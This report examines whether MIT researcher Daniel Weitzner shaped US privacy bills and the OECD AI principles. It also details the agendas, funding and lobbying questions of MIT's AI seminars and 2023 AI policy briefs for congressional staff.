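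| | Who could propose a code | Benefit of following an approved code |
|---|---|---|
| Kerry and Weitzner, 2019 | Industries, companies or advocacy groups | Counts as compliance |
| 2022 bill | Smaller companies, alone or in groups | Counts as compliance |
| 2024 bill | Eligible companies, alone or in groups | Presumption of compliance |

The resemblance is poor evidence that Weitzner influenced the bills. A 1998 law on children's privacy online already let industry groups submit guidelines to the FTC and treated companies that followed approved ones as compliant. The drafters could have copied the idea from that law. They also left out the part Kerry and Weitzner cared about most, a process that advocacy groups as well as companies could start.

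Kerry called the 2022 draft a "huge deal," according to Brookings' *Why the FTC should proceed with a privacy rulemaking*. A House subcommittee approved an amended version by voice vote the day after its introduction. Neither bill reached a full House vote.

### The OECD's AI principles

In May 2018 an OECD committee agreed to set up a group of experts to work out principles for AI. More than 50 people joined, from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the OECD (2024). The World Privacy Forum, which had a member in the group, confirms in its notice *OECD AI Expert Group; WPF delegate* that the third meeting was at MIT in January 2019.

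The OECD's list of participants includes two people from MIT, Taylor Reynolds and Jonathan Frankle, but not Weitzner, so it would be wrong to call him a member of the group. Reynolds is IPRI's technology policy director and a former OECD economist, and he later joined the OECD's wider network of AI experts. The OECD also thanks IPRI for hosting a meeting. IPRI therefore had a confirmed part in preparing the principles.

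During the visit Hal Abelson, an MIT professor and one of Weitzner's coauthors on *Keys Under Doormats*, spent half a day helping the OECD experts train and test a neural network. IPRI was set up to give this kind of practical help. The OECD credits the group's work as a whole with informing the recommendation that its Council adopted on May 22, 2019. It is impossible to isolate the effect of Abelson's help on the final text, because the experts had many other sources of advice and national governments had to approve the result.

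### What Weitzner recommended on AI

Weitzner gave his clearest dated advice on AI on January 15, 2019, at the MIT AI Policy Congress, a public conference that IPRI organized alongside the OECD meeting. His remarks arose from a disagreement about medical records, which researchers need to train systems that detect disease. Tom Price, a former US health secretary, said removing patients' identities was "absolutely the key" to progress. MIT researchers in the audience replied that truly anonymous patient data was virtually impossible.

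Weitzner proposed regulating what people do with the data. "We should agree on what are the permissible uses and the impermissible uses," he said, according to MIT News' *AI, the law, and our future*, and organizations should be accountable for following those rules. The economist Jason Furman gave a good example of such a rule, although he did not present it as AI policy. If insurers might use AI to predict who will fall ill and then refuse to cover them, the government can forbid insurers to deny coverage because of existing conditions. Patients then have some protection even if their data leaks or the prediction is accurate.

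This advice is in some tension with the article he wrote with Kerry five months later, which proposed that the FTC approve particular methods of removing identities. If the MIT researchers were right, an approved method could give companies legal certainty while patients remained identifiable. The two proposals are compatible only if the limits on use still apply after a company removes the names.

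Weitzner also argued that people would not trust AI unless government played a role, and urged governments to keep talking to computer scientists while the technology was still developing. He did not propose a new regulator or draft any legal text. R. David Edelman, who ran an IPRI project on technology and national security, doubted that general rules for AI were the right approach, since medicine, policing and transport have such different laws.

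The OECD principles match part of this advice. Under them, the people who build and operate AI systems should be accountable for how the systems work, and should keep track of data and decisions so that others can examine the results. But the principles are not binding, and they omit the more contentious part of Weitzner's proposal, a list of permitted and forbidden uses. Such a list is easier to write for a system with one job, such as reading mammograms, than for the general chatbots that became popular almost four years later, because users decide what to do with those chatbots.

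## What do MIT's briefings for congressional staff cover, and what is Weitzner's part in them?

MIT's recent briefings for congressional staff have mostly covered how AI works and how people could use it in fields such as defense, health and manufacturing. Weitzner has no documented part in them. He is not on the agenda of MIT's 2025 and 2026 AI seminars for staff, and MIT does not credit him in its 2023 policy briefs on AI.

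### The office that arranges the briefings

The MIT Washington Office helps faculty bring their research to policymakers and represents MIT's views on subjects such as science, education and research security. The same people have long done both jobs. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2010), reported that the office arranged for professors to brief congressional staff and that its three main employees were all registered lobbyists.

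David Goldston ran the office from 2017 to 2025. He had worked on Capitol Hill for more than 20 years, including six as chief of staff of the House Science Committee, according to Keystone's *David Goldston*. He had then directed government affairs at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

MIT's president put Karen Knutson in charge of the office from November 1, 2025 (Kornbluth, 2025, *New vice president for government affairs*). Knutson had been chief of staff to Senator Lisa Murkowski and later led a 60-person government affairs team at Chevron. Her job at MIT also covers state and local government. In late 2025 MIT advertised for a director to run the Washington Office under her, but I found no announcement of an appointment.

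### The April 2025 seminar

The best documented briefing is the Senior Congressional Staff Seminar on AI, held at MIT on April 16–18, 2025. The documents exist because MIT paid for travel, and House aides who take privately funded trips must get approval from the House Committee on Ethics beforehand and file a disclosure within 15 days of returning. The disclosure includes the agenda, the costs and a list of the House staff the sponsor invited.

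MIT and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private funder of research, paid for the seminar. One form covers four House aides and lists a cost of $1,200.58 for each, made up of $423.38 for transport, $582.00 for lodging and $195.20 for meals. In another filing with the House, MIT stated that its faculty had developed the agenda and that nobody from the foundation had helped plan the event.

MIT invited about 350 House staff, who worked for members of both parties, for the Speaker and the Democratic leader, and for committees including Energy and Commerce, Judiciary, and Appropriations. The House forms do not give total attendance, and any Senate staff would have reported under separate rules.

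On the first afternoon, an overview session explained how AI works and how it might develop, and a second session covered the strengths and limits of large language models and computer vision. Together they took two and three-quarter hours. Later sessions covered health, energy, industry, transportation, jobs and schools. The staff also toured a semiconductor facility and watched robots and drones.

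Security took up much more of the schedule than the basic technology did. Sessions on national security, cybersecurity, MIT's work with the Air Force and American dominance in AI filled about six and a half hours, including a lunch and a dinner. The dinner speaker was also due to explain how China built DeepSeek, an AI model that had drawn wide attention three months earlier.

No session had privacy or regulation in its title. Both subjects may have come up anyway, since the overview was meant to include issues for policymakers and the last day had an open discussion. Cybersecurity is close to IPRI's work, but the speakers in the cybersecurity session came from elsewhere in CSAIL and from Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center that MIT runs for the government.

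### Other years

MIT has brought senior congressional staff to campus for three-day seminars since about the early 2000s, according to an interview in the MIT Science Policy Initiative's *SPI Alumni Reunion in DC (Winter 2023)*. The subject changes, so a single agenda doesn't show what was covered in other years. In April 2022 the subject was "Technology and Policy Paths to Net Zero," according to a filing with the House Committee on Ethics. MIT also paid for three-day trips by House staff in April 2017 and April 2019, but it is unclear what they studied or who spoke.

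The seminar returned to AI from March 31 to April 2, 2026, again with money from Sloan. The MIT Washington Office and MIT Open Learning, the institute's online and digital education arm, organized it, according to the invitation in records from the House Committee on Ethics (2026).

| Subject | 2025 sessions | 2026 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| How AI works | Overview; foundation models | Overview; foundation models |
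| Security and China | National security; Air Force; cybersecurity; US dominance | National security; Air Force; competition with China |
| Society and policy | None by title | AI, data and society; ethics |
| Work and schools | Economy and workforce; K-12 education | Economy; workforce training; K-12 education |
| Other uses | Health; energy; industry; transportation | Scientific discovery; fusion energy; industry; transportation |

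The main addition was a 90-minute session called "AI, Data, and Society," about how the wide use of AI and its use of data affect society. This session was the closest to Weitzner's field, and its speakers included Alessandro Acquisti, an economist known for his research on privacy. Weitzner was not on the panel or anywhere else in the program. The organizers cut the closing question session from an hour to 30 minutes because the airline moved the staff's flight to an earlier time.

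### AI 101 on Capitol Hill

Two weeks later, on April 17, 2026, Jacob Andreas, an MIT computer scientist who studies how machines learn language, was to give House and Senate staff a one-hour briefing called "AI 101" in a House office building. According to the MIT Washington Office's *Upcoming MIT Policy Events*, he would define key terms, explain how developers train generative AI models, show examples of how the models fail, and take questions. Andreas had also given the overview at the seminar.

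The announcement does not mention Weitzner or IPRI. Andreas and Weitzner both belong to CSAIL, but it is a large laboratory, so this is not evidence that they worked on the briefing together.

No announcement of an IPRI briefing on Capitol Hill that names Weitzner has turned up either. This is weaker evidence that he wasn't involved than his absence from the seminars, because staff have no travel to disclose when a briefing is in their own building. He could also have briefed them at one of IPRI's closed-door meetings. R. David Edelman, one of his IPRI colleagues, has a session page at MIT Seminar XXI, which is a national security course rather than a congressional briefing.

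### The 2023 policy briefs

MIT's written advice on AI is more specific than the seminar agendas. The Washington Office and the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing led a project that produced a general framework for governing AI and four shorter briefs, on language models, jobs, labels for AI-generated content, and schools. *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* (Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston, 2023) argued that the government should start by applying existing law. Under its proposal, a law that covers an activity done without AI would also cover that activity done with AI, and the same agency would enforce it.

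A company might sell software that ranks job applicants, built on a general model such as GPT-4. Under the framework, the company would have to state the software's purpose before anyone used it, and employment law would apply to the software as it does to a human recruiter. An auditor could test the software for bias in advance, although the test applicants might differ from the real ones. Checking its decisions afterward would avoid that problem but might require confidential records. The company and the employer would be mainly responsible for any failure, but the maker of the general model might share responsibility if the model had not performed as promised.

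The makers of general chatbots cannot list every use in advance, so Huttenlocher and colleagues suggested that the government could require these companies to disclose whether they intended particular uses, such as medical advice, and to add guardrails against unintended ones. Companies might also have to monitor how people used their products, as drug makers often do. For problems that no existing agency could handle, Congress might need a new agency with as narrow a scope as possible.

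Applying existing law first draws on agencies' knowledge of the risks in their fields. But it works less well for privacy, because the United States has no comprehensive privacy law to extend. If a fitness app may lawfully share a user's heart readings, applying the same rule to an AI system does not protect the user any better. Huttenlocher and colleagues recognized that AI greatly increases the power to conduct surveillance, and they wanted stricter regulation of that use. But on personal data more broadly, they asked only that any rules not constrain AI more than other technologies.

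The emphasis on stated purposes and audits resembles Weitzner's work on accountable systems, but many other people have proposed both. MIT EECS's *MIT group releases white papers on governance of AI* lists the framework's three authors and the 13 members of the committee that guided them, and Weitzner is not among them. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *AI Policy Briefs* does not credit him or IPRI on the shorter briefs either. Hal Abelson, who has written with Weitzner, is one of the schools brief's authors, so the two groups did overlap.

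### One aide and one bill

An aide to Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended the 2025 seminar. Trahan later proposed the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI systems (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The agenda is not evidence that the seminar led to the bill.

The aide's attendance shows that someone in Trahan's office had the chance to hear MIT's experts, which is the first of the four levels of evidence. The office may have sent an aide because Trahan was already interested in regulating AI. The aide may also have learned more from other experts, or had little to do with the bill. Even if the seminar shaped the bill, the credit would go to the speakers, who did not include Weitzner.

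### Education or lobbying?

The case for these briefings is that staff have to write laws about technology that few of them have studied. In a filing with the U.S. House of Representatives, Representative Valerie Foushee's lead aide on AI policy wrote that the seminar would offer insights from leading researchers on subjects related to the job. Stanford runs a similar program, most recently on August 10–12, 2026, and also pays for flights and lodging. In an earlier booklet, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence*, the organizers said openly that they hoped staff would use the lessons "to shape and guide legislation."

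Universities also have their own interests in what Congress decides. According to MIT's *Vice President for Government Affairs*, Knutson's duties include a Washington strategy that supports the institute's "fiscal health, and autonomy." At both AI seminars, staff heard over lunch about the Air Force's joint AI program with MIT. MIT's invitees included staff of the House Appropriations Committee, which writes the bills that fund the Air Force. The Washington Office employee who moderated the 2026 national security session has chaired a defense task force for the Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities.

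House rules allow a university that employs lobbyists to pay for three days of travel. Most other organizations that employ a registered lobbyist may pay only for travel to a one-day event, normally with one night's lodging, and their lobbyists may have almost no role in planning it.

Critics objected when Harvard's 2018 orientation for 65 newly elected members of Congress included several lobbyists as part of the program. At least two lawmakers called for a review of the program in light of House ethics rules, according to The Harvard Crimson (2018). Harvard's panels were off the record, but MIT's agendas are public, so readers can see who spoke and what the institute chose to emphasize.

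The technical sessions are probably worth having despite these interests. An explanation of how developers train a model is useful to staff whatever MIT wants from Congress, and other experts can easily check it. The sessions on defense and American dominance need more caution, because a description of MIT's research can also be an argument for funding it. The 2023 framework needs the same caution, because it asked the government to spend more on public research into AI, especially large language models. That may be good policy, but MIT would be an obvious candidate for the money, and one of the three people who wrote the framework ran MIT's Washington Office.
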